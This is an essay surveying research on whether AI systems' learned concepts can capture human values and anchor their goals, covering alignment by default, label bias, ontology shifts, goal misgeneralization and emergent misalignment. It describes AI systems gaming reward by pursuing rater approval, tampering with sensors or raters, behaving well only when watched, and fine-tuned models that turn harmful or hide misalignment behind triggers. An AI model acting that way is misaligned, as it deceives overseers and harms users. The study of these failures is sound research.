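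The prediction account and the reward account may therefore describe two ends of a range. An agent with one fixed goal can get by with concepts suited only to that goal. An agent whose goals vary widely, as people's do, is better off with a general model. If its memory is limited, clusters that predict many things are a good way to build that model. This is probably the strongest reason to expect capable agents to have predictive clusters, but it supports Davis's modest view that clusters help agents pursue what they care about, rather than the claim that clusters are what they care about.

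### Goals in the way an agent divides the world

If an agent's goals influence which distinctions it draws, its concepts may reveal something about its goals. Aronowitz illustrates this in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* with three robots that work in the same hedge mazes. The first finds its way through the mazes and needs only a floor plan. The second trims the hedges, so it has to represent their height and length. The third clears objects off the paths, so it has to represent where they are and how heavy they are. Someone who knew only which distinctions each robot drew could probably guess its job.

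She uses a formula from earlier work in psychology for how good a way of dividing things up is:

value of a representation = expected reward from the best plan made with it − cost of using it

An engineer could fix the robots' rewards first and then use this formula to choose their representations. The representations would then just reflect the rewards, and we could say that the robots' values consisted entirely of their rewards.

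Aronowitz argues that people aren't like this. She imagines Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she keeps meat and dairy apart. But when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, and this leads her to different meals than if she had asked whether she wanted something spicy. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her old way of life, because it still shapes how she divides up her options, and so what she does.

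She supports this with research on how people divide what they see into events. In one study, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought something new had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press the key when a person changed direction. French tends to use a new verb for each change, as in "Anna comes in and climbs the stairs", while German can cover both movements with one verb. French speakers seem to have picked up this division from their language, rather than from caring more about changes of direction.

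People's categories therefore have several sources, including language, culture and perhaps their past values, as well as what they currently want. Aronowitz doesn't know of any experiment that tests whether past values persist in this way. She infers that they might from the fact that memories are slow to change. Someone could also say that Masha has kept a habit from her old values, rather than the values themselves. Either way, a person who inferred Masha's current wishes from her categories alone would get them wrong. Someone who inferred what a system wants from its clusters could make the same mistake.

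### How values shift human categories

Values also affect which members of a category people think of first. Knobe and Cushman, in *The common effect of value on prioritized memory and category representation*, review studies which found that judging something to be good has much the same effect as seeing it often. Grandmothers who bake well seem more typical than grandmothers who are too busy for their grandchildren, even after researchers allow for how common each kind is. People also tend to see good things as more normal, so if they come to think that tables ought to be large, they set a higher standard for a "large table".

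In one experiment, people saw a series of unfamiliar objects of different lengths. Some learned that the longer objects were more valuable, and others learned that the shorter ones were. The researchers then asked for the length of the first object that came to mind. A simple formula fitted the answers best:

chance that a length comes to mind ∝ how often it occurs × e^(τ × its value)

τ measures how strongly value affects what comes to people's minds. Suppose τ is 1, 30% of the objects are long, and long objects have a value of 1 and short ones a value of 0. Long objects then get a weight of 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and short ones a weight of 0.7, so a long object comes to mind 54% of the time. If only 1% of the objects are long, a long object comes to mind less than 3% of the time. Value therefore adds more percentage points for things that are already fairly common.

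Knobe and Cushman suspect that memory is responsible. People pay more attention to valuable things, store them better and recall them more easily. If someone's idea of an artist depends on the artists they remember, it will be skewed towards great ones. The resulting formula has the same form, because the share of remembered objects with a given feature depends on how often the feature occurs multiplied by how likely people are to remember an object that has it. They present this as a hypothesis and accept that value might affect memory and categories separately. If the hypothesis is right, cancer should seem a more typical illness than its frequency alone would imply, since people have good reason to remember terrible diseases, but they leave this for others to test.

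The meaning of "good" isn't always obvious here. The best tiger could be the most ferocious or the safest to meet. The effect seems to depend more on how good a thing is of its kind than on whether a person wants one, which fits Rosch's distinction between typicality and liking.

These studies are about typicality and what comes to mind, so they don't show that people with different values form different categories. Two people might agree about which women are grandmothers and still picture different ones. But the results are evidence against the idea that human categories simply record how things are distributed. If we think of a category as a cluster with a centre, people's values seem to shift the centre towards the members they think are good, and away from where a learner that only counted grandmothers would put it.

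### Boundaries that values draw

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that values can also determine where a category ends. He calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on what someone values. MinibearRex later reposted his essay for discussion in *Seq Rerun Unnatural Categories*.

He begins with poisons. Hemlock, cyanide and viper venom share little that distinguishes them from water and carrots, so we have to look at what substances do to people to find out which are poisonous. This is still easy because living people and dead people form two clearly separate clusters, and "poison" means something that moves a person from the first to the second.

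Suppose one substance destroys a kidney and another destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. We call only the second fatal. Yudkowsky thinks this is because we care much more about brains than about kidneys. The example isn't very convincing, since losing most of your brain also changes far more of what anyone could predict about you than losing a kidney does. A system that only made predictions would probably make the same distinction.

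Yudkowsky's intermediate cases are stronger. If a poison severely damages someone's brain without completely destroying it, people who agree about all the damage may still disagree about whether the poison killed that person. More observations won't settle this unless they first agree on which facts count. "True happiness" is similar. Someone with an electrode constantly stimulating the pleasure centre of their brain resembles a happy person in many ways, but whether we call them truly happy depends largely on whether we think this is a good way to live. He expects most things that people value for their own sake to be like this.

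The exact boundary of a concept rarely matters in everyday use, because few things lie near it. Two people whose concepts of a paperclip differ slightly will still pick out the same objects on a desk. If they aren't sure about something, they can check whether it holds paper. But suppose an AI system's goal is to make paperclips, and it learned the concept from ordinary-sized examples. It might consider making paperclips out of a few molecules. Whether these should count depends on what its designers wanted, and they may never have thought about it. Testing whether they hold paper can't settle the question, because the designers wanted paperclips for their own sake.

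*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, notes that work on natural latents repeatedly uses examples like gases, dogs, teacups and trees. It rarely deals with friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, though these are closer to what people want from an AI system. One commenter suggested adding honesty, and asked whether setting out an ant trap is dishonest, since the ants carry poison home believing it is food. Most people would say no, perhaps because they don't think of themselves as communicating with ants. They also wouldn't call it dishonest to ambush an enemy in wartime, though many would if the ambushers had first raised a white flag.

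Another reply explained this by saying that words such as "honesty", "pest" and "contamination" include a judgment of good or bad. Ambushes are at most a borderline case of dishonesty, because "dishonest" implies that something is bad and people sometimes approve of ambushes. If this is right, a learner without access to human judgments can't fully learn the concept of honesty, however much deception it observes.

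A defender can answer that human judgments are part of the world too. Slugs, aphids and pigeons have very little in common except that gardeners consider them pests. But a learner that watches gardeners will see them trap slugs, spray aphids and put up nets against pigeons, while they feed robins. A variable for "things gardeners want to get rid of" would help it predict all of this. An alien could form the concept for the same reason, without sharing the gardeners' dislike of pests.

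This seems to be a good answer, but it changes the value claim. The cluster forms because the learner is predicting people, so the cluster depends on which people the learner observes and how well it understands them. To classify a new animal as a pest, the learner has to predict how gardeners will react to it. For honesty or happiness, it may have to predict the outcome of a long moral argument. It would then need a model of much of the human mind, which is far more than it needs to group similar birds.

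### Looking for values in language models

Language models learn from a vast amount of human judgment, so if prediction can produce concepts of what people care about, they should have such concepts. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) was an early test of this.

Freire and colleagues wanted to know whether they could recover people's judgments of pleasantness from models' embeddings without training on those judgments. They used about 23,000 pairs of short descriptions from a collection called ETHICS, in which people had judged which description in each pair was more pleasant. In one pair, someone buys a new toothbrush, and its bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums.

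For each pair, the researchers gave a model the two descriptions in one order and then in the other, often within a sentence such as "A is more pleasant than B", and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then found the first principal component, the direction in which these differences varied most. They used people's judgments only to decide which end of it meant "more pleasant". With the best model, an OpenAI model for embedding text, using this single direction identified the more pleasant description in 73.7% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large reached 74.6% after training on all the labelled pairs.

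That is impressive for a method that used so little human guidance, but the set-up made the task much easier. The descriptions in a pair often share their first sentence and differ mainly in how pleasant they are, so subtracting one embedding from the other removes much of their other content. Some of the prompts also mentioned pleasantness. When Freire and colleagues embedded the descriptions separately, the best result fell to 68.4%. Both figures are the best of many combinations of models and prompts, so they are somewhat higher than a typical result. The experiment shows that the model represented pleasantness in a way that was easy to extract, but not whether someone who looked for the main directions in ordinary text, without knowing what they wanted, would have noticed it.

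Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked at a wider range of values and checked whether the directions they found affected what a model writes. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which include achievement, benevolence and conformity. They collected a model's answers to thousands of questions from real conversations and had another language model sort the answers by whether they expressed a given value. To find a direction for each value, they averaged the first model's internal activity over the answers that expressed it and subtracted the average for those that didn't.

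They did this once with no special instructions and once after telling the model which value to hold. They then added each direction back into the model's activity while it filled in a values questionnaire. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, adding the direction found without instructions raised the score for the matching value by an average of 1.74 points on a six-point scale, compared with 2.21 for the direction found with instructions. Directions found using English answers also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

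The two directions for a value overlapped only partly. Han and colleagues removed the part they shared and tested what was left of each. The rest of the direction found without instructions raised the score by only 0.47, while the rest of the direction found with instructions still raised it by 1.62. They think the direction found with instructions partly makes the model follow instructions more closely in general. So a direction that makes a model talk about benevolence may be something other than a concept of benevolence.

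The questionnaire results probably overstate how well the method works, since Han and colleagues used the same questionnaire to choose where in the model to add the directions and how strongly. But the directions also changed the model's results on two other tests, one with dilemmas in which values conflict and the other based on natural conversations. This is good evidence that the model has some internal representation of these values and uses it when it writes.

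Han and colleagues' result is weaker evidence that prediction alone produced that representation. They needed labelled answers to find the directions, and the models had already been trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. In a space with 3,584 dimensions, labelled examples will also yield a direction for almost any distinction a researcher chooses. A more direct test would take a model trained only to predict text, find the variables that best explain its activity without labels, and only then check whether some of them match human values. To learn whether such variables come from the world or from what people say about it, researchers would have to repeat the test on a learner that had watched people but never read anything they wrote.

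## Attaching an AI system's goal to a learned cluster

A language model can have a concept of benevolence without trying to be benevolent. Similarly, a system that plans gardens can have a concept of a robin without aiming to attract any. Its world model predicts the results of each plan, including how many robins would come, and its goal is whatever it uses to choose between those predictions. To give it the goal of attracting robins, someone has to make it rank the plans by how many robins it expects.

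One way to give an AI system a goal about robins is to find the variable for robins inside the system and connect it to the part that ranks plans. To do this, people would have to know how the system encodes robins. Sparse autoencoders, one tool for finding such encodings, give different lists of concepts from one run to the next.

The more usual way is to train the system on results that people have labeled good or bad. Training changes the network's weights in small steps so that it ranks the good results higher. If the network already estimates the number of robins, it can improve quickly by giving that estimate more weight. Building a new concept from pixels would take many more steps, so training tends to reuse existing variables.

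The system can also reuse the wrong variable. If every garden with more robins also had more sparrows, the labels would fit "songbirds" as well as "robins". The designers could fix this by adding gardens with many sparrows but no robins and labelling them as bad. Separating "robins" from "what the labeller takes to be robins" is much harder, because the labels come from the labeller.

### Alignment by default

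In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth estimates about a 10% chance that AI systems will come to pursue human values even if nobody invents a special method to make them do so.

He begins with a computer model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The model could predict everything they do, so it must contain their values, but those values are no easier to find there than in the people themselves. Even with a model that predicts this well, nobody could make those values an AI system's goal without a way to pick them out from all the molecules.

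Real networks can't track every molecule, though, and many have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, a summary of everything about a tree that is relevant to things far away from it.

Wentworth then extends this to values. A good concept of a human should include information about what humans value, just as a good concept of a tree includes information about its branches. He gives a 70% chance that many kinds of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, will end up with a simple representation of human values. There are reasons to doubt that values form a cluster at all, and Wentworth has since said that nearly everyone he talked to about the essay missed the distinction between values and the things people value. He is fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other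 people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about values themselves, which vary more between cultures.

The next step is to train the system on data about what people want. These data are only a proxy for human values, since a rater may approve of something that only looks good. A system trained from scratch might learn the proxy, but one that has already learned to predict people would have a representation of their values and could score well immediately by using it. Wentworth hopes the data will be too noisy for the system to discover that it could do even better by modelling how people collected the data.

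The data therefore have to be good enough for the system to detect that human values fit them, but not good enough to reveal the details of the collection process. Wentworth calls this a window and admits that it may not exist. He expects most training objectives to fail, but people might try many of them and keep the systems that seem to do what they want. The main danger is that this would also favour systems that only appear to work.

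If the system has a simple representation of human values, he gives this second step a 10–20% chance of success. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, which fits his overall figure of about 10%. He suggests perhaps half that for the long run, because the first system would have to help people design safe successors, and those people would have no sure way to check that it shared their values.

One reviewer restated the proposal as a claim that concepts learned from prediction reduce the number of labels a learner needs to identify human values, much as they help a child learn a word. This seems right, but the reviewer adds that the learner still needs some labels. It also needs some assumption about how the labels relate to what people want, and that assumption may be wrong.

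### A rival that fits the labels better

Wentworth himself explains the main objection in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue with Eli Tyre. Tyre imagines giving a powerful AI system a trillion examples of situations he would call happy, such as picnics and reading on a rainy day, along with near misses such as going camping and hating it. Wentworth expects the system to have a roughly human concept of happiness, which it could learn even without the labels. But he doubts that training would make this concept its goal. The system would also have a concept of the process that produces the ratings, and whenever the ratings differ from happiness during training, it gets more reward by aiming for high ratings.

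A few labelling mistakes can make an unintended concept fit the training data better than the intended one. Suppose designers want a system to learn the concept "there are robins in the garden", so labellers look at a photograph of each garden and mark whether it has robins. They mislabel 2% of the gardens because they mistake a painted wooden robin for a real one. Out of 1,000 labels, the intended concept fits 980, while the concept "a labeller would think the photograph shows robins" fits all 1,000.

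We can measure this advantage by how briefly a learner could record the labels. If it uses the intended concept, it also has to record which labels don't fit. With a 2% error rate, the cost per label is:

0.02 × log₂(1/0.02) + 0.98 × log₂(1/0.98) = 0.141 bits

For 1,000 labels, this comes to about 141 bits. The rival has no exceptions, but its description may be longer because it must include how labellers look at photographs. Suppose this adds 50 bits.

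| Labels | Bits to record exceptions to "robins" | Extra bits to describe the rival | Shorter overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 50 | Robins |
| 350 | about 50 | 50 | Roughly equal |
| 1,000 | 141 | 50 | Rival |

With more than about 350 labels, the learner does better with the rival. It also needs about two dozen labels to single out "robins" if it starts with a million equally likely concepts, nearly all of them unrelated to robins. In this example, Wentworth's window therefore runs from about 25 labels to about 350. More careful labellers would widen it. If they made mistakes in only 0.1% of cases, the upper end would rise to about 4,400 labels.

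Real networks probably face a similar trade-off even though they don't add up bits like this, because training reduces their errors and seems to favour simple solutions.

The 2% of mistakes matter because they follow a pattern. If the labellers had pressed the wrong button at random, no concept could predict which labels were wrong. The learner could memorize the mistakes, but that would save almost nothing, because it takes about 138 bits to specify which 20 labels out of 1,000 are wrong. Experiments with deliberately mislabelled images fit this. Networks stayed close to 90% accurate when the correct label was only slightly more common than the next most common one, but fell to about 50% when a particular wrong label became as common as the correct one.

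Tyre doubts that a system would end up caring only about ratings. Early in training, it has no clear model of the rating process, so the labels should first attach its goals to simpler ideas, such as "don't hurt people", and some of these goals might survive. He admits that this requires the system to generalize by just the right amount. If it generalizes too little, it might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but fail to extend the rule to birch-handled ones. If it generalizes too much, it might attribute all of its labels to the rating process and aim for high ratings instead.

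Punishing bad behaviour in a simulation may not help. Suppose the designers simulate a situation in which the system could force the raters' fingers onto the approval button, and penalise it whenever it does. Wentworth points out that a system seeking the real raters' approval would also behave well in this simulation, because the real raters are watching. The training would reward its good behaviour without changing its goal.

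Tyre's point about timing agrees with the table, where the intended concept is ahead when there are few labels, and it gives designers a reason to use a small number of careful labels. But the point is weaker for a language model that has read about reviewers, examiners and people being fooled before it gets any labels. Such a model may already represent what labellers would approve of, so the rival concept might take far fewer than 50 extra bits. It probably also has concepts of what various groups say about values, and any of these might fit the labels better than the values themselves.

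The designers could instead have the system take account of what the labellers believed. If the system detects that a labeller mistook a wooden robin for a real one, it can infer which label they would have given had they known it was wooden. This approach is promising, but it depends on a good model of the labellers' beliefs, and even then more than one set of values may fit the labels.

### Smiles and power sockets

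Yudkowsky raised a related problem in *Magical Categories* (2008). He was responding to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then giving more intelligent machines the goal of producing it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would be at least as good as humans at telling a smiley face from a person.

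Yudkowsky answers with a story he says may not be true. Army researchers trained a network to tell whether a photograph of a forest contained camouflaged tanks. It also did well on photographs they had held back from training. But they had taken all the tank photographs on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had only learned to recognize the weather. The labels fitted both the tanks and the weather, and the researchers didn't notice because they were thinking about tanks. Yudkowsky calls a category "magical" if people expect a machine to learn it from examples just because it seems obvious to them.

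Part of this objection is now out of date. A system that has learned to predict a great deal of text and many pictures has a concept of a person and would rarely confuse one with a smiley face. But if training attached the system's goal to smiles, it could know that the molecular faces aren't happy people and still make more of them.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts more of Wentworth's argument in his review of *Alignment By Default*. If someone who doesn't speak your language points to one power socket and then another, you will probably think they mean power sockets, not places where you shouldn't put a screwdriver. In the same way, a system with the right concepts could learn from a few examples which one people mean. Byrnes thinks concepts differ in how prominent they are. People can form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part", but it would hardly ever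 occur to them. He attributes these differences partly to the world and partly to a learner's built-in expectations, such as that patterns recur and tend to occupy one region of space and time.

Byrnes is less hopeful about human values. The phrase might mean whatever an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection, but he says he wouldn't recognize that even if he saw ten examples. It might instead mean what people mean when they talk about human values. A system could learn this from text whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, but he calls the result a mess of contradictions. He expects that a system pursuing "human values" in the sense used by the average YouTube video would produce a lot of showy virtue and little improvement in the world.

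He considers Wentworth's 10% much too high. Even so, he thinks designers should build a system's goals from learned concepts, such as following human norms or trying to do what its programmer wants. These are probably better targets than human values as a whole, because people can more easily recognize examples of them. But "what my programmer wants" is close to "what my programmer would approve of", so mistaken labels remain a problem even with a narrower concept.

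### Narrow training with broad effects

Some experiments on language models show that fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can strengthen a concept that no one mentioned. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning to the user. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from the original model. The misaligned answers included harmful advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

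Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class, so flawed code alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause misalignment. The original examples fitted at least two concepts, "write insecure code" and "harm the person you are talking to", and training apparently strengthened something like the second. Examples in which the user asked for the flaws did not fit that concept.

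*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, found the same effect with bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each area, the researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on wrong answers caused more misalignment than fine-tuning on insecure code, and the amount was similar for all eight areas. The researchers attribute the difference from code to how they generated the advice, not to anything special about code. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. This may be because a subtle mistake looks more like deliberate deception, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

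The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Several directions had become more active, and the one that mattered most was already active in the original model when it processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this direction to the original model's activity made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a fine-tuned model's activity improved that model's answers. These results are strong evidence that fine-tuning worked partly by strengthening a concept the model already had.

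In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found much the same in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model. They fine-tuned copies of it on different kinds of harmful advice and found a direction in one copy that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. Removing this direction from the other copies largely stopped their misaligned behaviour too, so the copies evidently relied on much the same direction despite their different training data.

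In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of emergent misalignment before fine-tuning. They recorded internal activity as two versions of a model read the evaluation questions, one trained only to predict text and the other also trained to follow instructions. In both versions, the activity helped predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also shifted the activity in similar directions for the training prompts and the evaluation questions, with moderate to high overlap. These results fit the idea that training strengthens existing directions, but predicting alignment from the activity doesn't show that those directions caused the behaviour.

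Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules, but found no convincing case in which the model fitted the narrow training data equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, by penalizing changes to its other answers. But the broadly misaligned solution fitted the training data equally well with smaller changes to the weights, so training that moves in small steps would probably find it first.

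These results support part of Wentworth's argument. Training on a few thousand examples about one subject changed a model's behaviour on many others, apparently through a concept it had already learned. If training can strengthen a broad concept of a harmful character, it may also be able to strengthen one of a good character. The OpenAI researchers also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model's good behaviour, at least on their tests.

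But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can confine misalignment to certain contexts without removing it. Its experiments included training GPT-4o on data containing different shares of insecure code, then asking it the same kinds of question with and without a programming cue, such as a code template. Several of these cues triggered misaligned answers. Average misalignment rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share, and on others it appeared suddenly above a threshold. Someone who tested the model only with ordinary questions might therefore conclude that the remedy had worked when the model would still give harmful answers to a programmer.

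The experiments also show that training can produce much broader behaviour than its examples seem to call for. A person who wanted only insecure code, perhaps to test a security scanner, could end up with a model that tells users to harm themselves. Even the misaligned GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to most of the eight questions, so fine-tuning hadn't replaced its behaviour with a single new goal. The directions that researchers found seem to represent what kind of character is speaking, which is quite different from an outcome in the world that a planning system's goal could be attached to, such as a garden with more robins.

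### Whether human-like concepts make values easier to learn

A system that reuses its existing concepts should learn people's values more easily when those concepts resemble people's own. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with a multi-armed bandit task, in which the learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees the reward for that action only. The actions were short written descriptions, and the rewards were based on how people had judged them. The researchers also collected judgments from people and several language models of how similar the actions were.

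Similarity lets a learner avoid bad actions it has never tried. If it gets a low reward for reading a friend's diary and represents the friend's letters as similar to the diary, it can avoid reading the letters too. A learner that groups the diary with library books might instead stop borrowing books and still read the letters.

Wynn and colleagues predicted from theory that human-like representations would help learners, then confirmed it for judgments of morality and later for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. Learners with more human-like representations explored more safely and generalized better. This is good evidence that the right concepts help, though the learners were choosing among written descriptions, which is far simpler than acting in the world.

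Muttenthaler and other colleagues later retrained image networks to match people's judgments of similarity, in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). The retrained networks generalized better and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of image. The results show that human-like concepts are useful for learning, but the tasks involved recognizing objects, so they did not test whether such concepts help with learning values.

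Wynn and colleagues' learners also had an advantage that a real system would lack. The researchers used people's judgments both to reward the learners and to score them, so a learner that aimed for approval would score as well as one that aimed for what people value. A harder test would be to reward a learner using judgments that are predictably wrong in a few cases, such as approval of a lie that nobody noticed, and then see whether it learns to value honesty or only to avoid being caught.

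## Whether a goal stated in clusters stays fixed

Suppose training gives a garden-planning system the goal its designers intended, a garden with many robins. The goal could still go wrong later. The system might replace the world model that contains its robin cluster. The world might change so that the features that used to identify robins no longer occur together. Or the system might search so many possible gardens that it finds one that fits the cluster extremely well but has no robins.

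### Replacing the world model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an example of an ontology change. An agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which is easy to state in terms of how atoms move. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, so it can no longer tell which states of the world meet its goal.

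The designers could avoid this by defining the goal over the agent's sensor readings, since the possible readings don't depend on the model. But they care about the temperature of the room, and an agent that cared only about the thermometer reading might tamper with the thermometer. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also proposes defining goals over a learned model of the environment, and acknowledges that this requires some assumptions about what the environment is like.

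De Blanc tries to translate the goal from the old model to the new one. In his set-up, each model has a list of hidden states, the odds that each action leads from one state to another, and the odds of each observation in each state. He looks for a map that gives, for every new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The agent can then value the new states:

value of a new state = Σ (probability that it corresponds to an old state) × (value of that old state)

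A good map lets the agent use either model in place of the other. The agent translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back. It then compares this prediction with the one the new model makes directly. De Blanc makes the same comparison in the other direction and for observations, adds up all the differences, and searches for the maps that make the total smallest.

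He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search was roughly this:

| New square | Corresponding old square | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
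| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent's goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But this is an easy case, because the agent sees something at the right end that it sees nowhere else. If its goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would give the new fourth square a value of 1 and the new third square a value of about 0.5. That is sensible if the designers wanted the agent one step from the right end, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from a door at the left end. Both descriptions pick out the same square in the old corridor. The method uses only the structure of the two models, so it can't take account of why the designers chose that square.

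De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It needs a finite list of states and the same sensors and actions in both models, and it takes too much computation for large models. It would be hard to apply to a neural network, which doesn't come with a list of states to match.

### One more dimension

Sometimes the new model keeps all the old features and adds one. Suppose that people living on a flat surface have drawn a rectangle and forbidden anyone to enter it, and they then discover that space also has height. Someone could now pass over the rectangle. If R(x, y) says whether a point on the surface is forbidden, the new rule R′(x, y, h) only has to agree with it at ground level:

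R′(x, y, 0) = R(x, y)

The walls could rise forever or stop at any height, and the old rule doesn't determine which. In general, if all of someone's values concern N features, those values don't determine what to do about feature N + 1.

The invention of aeroplanes similarly forced people to decide how far up a landowner's rights extended. If they had extended without limit, pilots would have needed permission from everyone whose land they crossed. Courts and legislators limited those rights, probably reasoning that a plane high overhead does the owner no harm, that nobody could fly if they had to ask every owner, and that a ban would be very hard to enforce. But nations kept control of the air above their territory, and foreign aircraft still need permission to enter it. Property lines and national borders had worked in much the same way on the ground, but people extended them differently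 into the air because they had drawn them for different reasons.

Many new dimensions cause no trouble. For example, children who learn to distinguish a drink's volume from its height can find out which glass they prefer by drinking from both.

An AI system that has learned to stay inside a box is a harder case. If it learned this rule in terms of classical physics and then learns quantum mechanics, in which location is less clearly defined, it might find a way out that the rule doesn't cover. Defenders of learned goals point out that physicists who study quantum mechanics don't start jumping out of windows. They still want to be healthy and see their friends, and a fall would hurt them however they described it. An AI system would need something equally fixed. One suggestion is to keep defining its rewards over the old model, so that it uses quantum mechanics to predict what will happen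 and classical physics to judge the result. It would then need a translation between the two, which is the problem de Blanc was trying to solve.

### Features that come apart

The world can also change while the model stays the same. In the earlier example of songbirds and ducks, being small and perching in trees were equally strong evidence that a bird was a songbird. If small birds that never perch in trees become common, their size and their not perching cancel out as evidence. The learner then has odds of 1.5 to 1, which only reflect how common songbirds used to be. A person who wants more songbirds may care a lot about whether these birds count as songbirds, but the cluster gives almost no guidance.

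In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, the AI safety researcher describes "model splintering", which happens when the features or concepts on which someone built a goal break down. He calls extending the old concept to the new situation "concept extrapolation". *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) calls this "value extrapolation" when the concept is a goal or a value. Armstrong's examples range from a car painted an unfamiliar colour, which is obviously still a car, to a complete change of ontology.

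He observes that an old concept may have more than one successor. People once had a single idea of heat, based on how hot or cold the day felt. Physicists now define temperature by how energy changes with entropy, while psychologists and neuroscientists study how warm things feel. "Honour", which people in some societies had treated as one thing, similarly split into personal integrity, reputation, rank and chastity.

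*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied a simple case in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. The researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same rewards in training as getting the coin.

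In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an algorithm that tries to find both goals. Their agent learned from ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels without rewards, where the coin was in random places. The algorithm compared images from the two sets of levels and produced two candidate goals, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person looked at an image for each candidate and chose the coin, and the agent trained on the new levels using that goal. The researchers then tested it and three other agents on 50,000 more levels.

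| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, sometimes jumping, without having learned anything | 55.5% |
| Trained in the usual way | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of the two candidate goals | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal that a person chose | 71.7% |

Even the first agent does fairly well because many coins lie on the way to the right-hand end. The last agent's lead over the first is more than four times the usual agent's. In at least one level it went back for a coin that the usual agent ignored, so it does seem to pursue coins. But it had also practised on levels with moved coins, which the usual agent had not. The test did not include an agent that had received real rewards on such levels, so it is hard to judge how good 71.7% is. Armstrong's company owns the algorithm and ran the test itself. The test also covered only two candidate goals in one simple game, and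 human values are far more complex.

More varied training also helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level went on to find coins anywhere in new levels. This is simpler than concept extrapolation, but it works only if the designers know in advance which features that appear together in training might later appear separately.

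Language models can also learn the wrong one of two features that occur together. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models between 5 and 40 examples of a user's choices between AI assistants. A user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that is fair and uses informal language. The models then had to predict whether the user would choose harm avoidance with informal language or fairness with formal language. On average, they followed the value only 30% of the time, and larger models did so slightly less often than smaller ones.

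The examples fit both explanations, so a model that predicts the user will stick with formal language isn't strictly wrong. However, telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the figure only somewhat, and it stayed below 50%. The models were predicting a stranger's choices from a prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about which goals they would acquire in training. It does suggest that models won't favor a value over a surface feature just because people consider the value more important.

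### Pursuing the label

A cluster can also fail when neither the model nor the world has changed, simply because the system searches hard for things that fit it. Suppose a learner tells robins from other birds by the redness of their breasts. Other birds average 0 on some scale and robins average 2. Both follow bell curves with a variance of 1, and the two groups are equally common. The log-odds that a bird with redness x is a robin are:

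x²/2 − (x − 2)²/2 = 2x − 2

This rises in a straight line forever, while robins themselves become extremely rare as x moves away from 2.

| Redness | Log-odds of being a robin | Probability of being a robin | Density of robins, compared with its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.14 |
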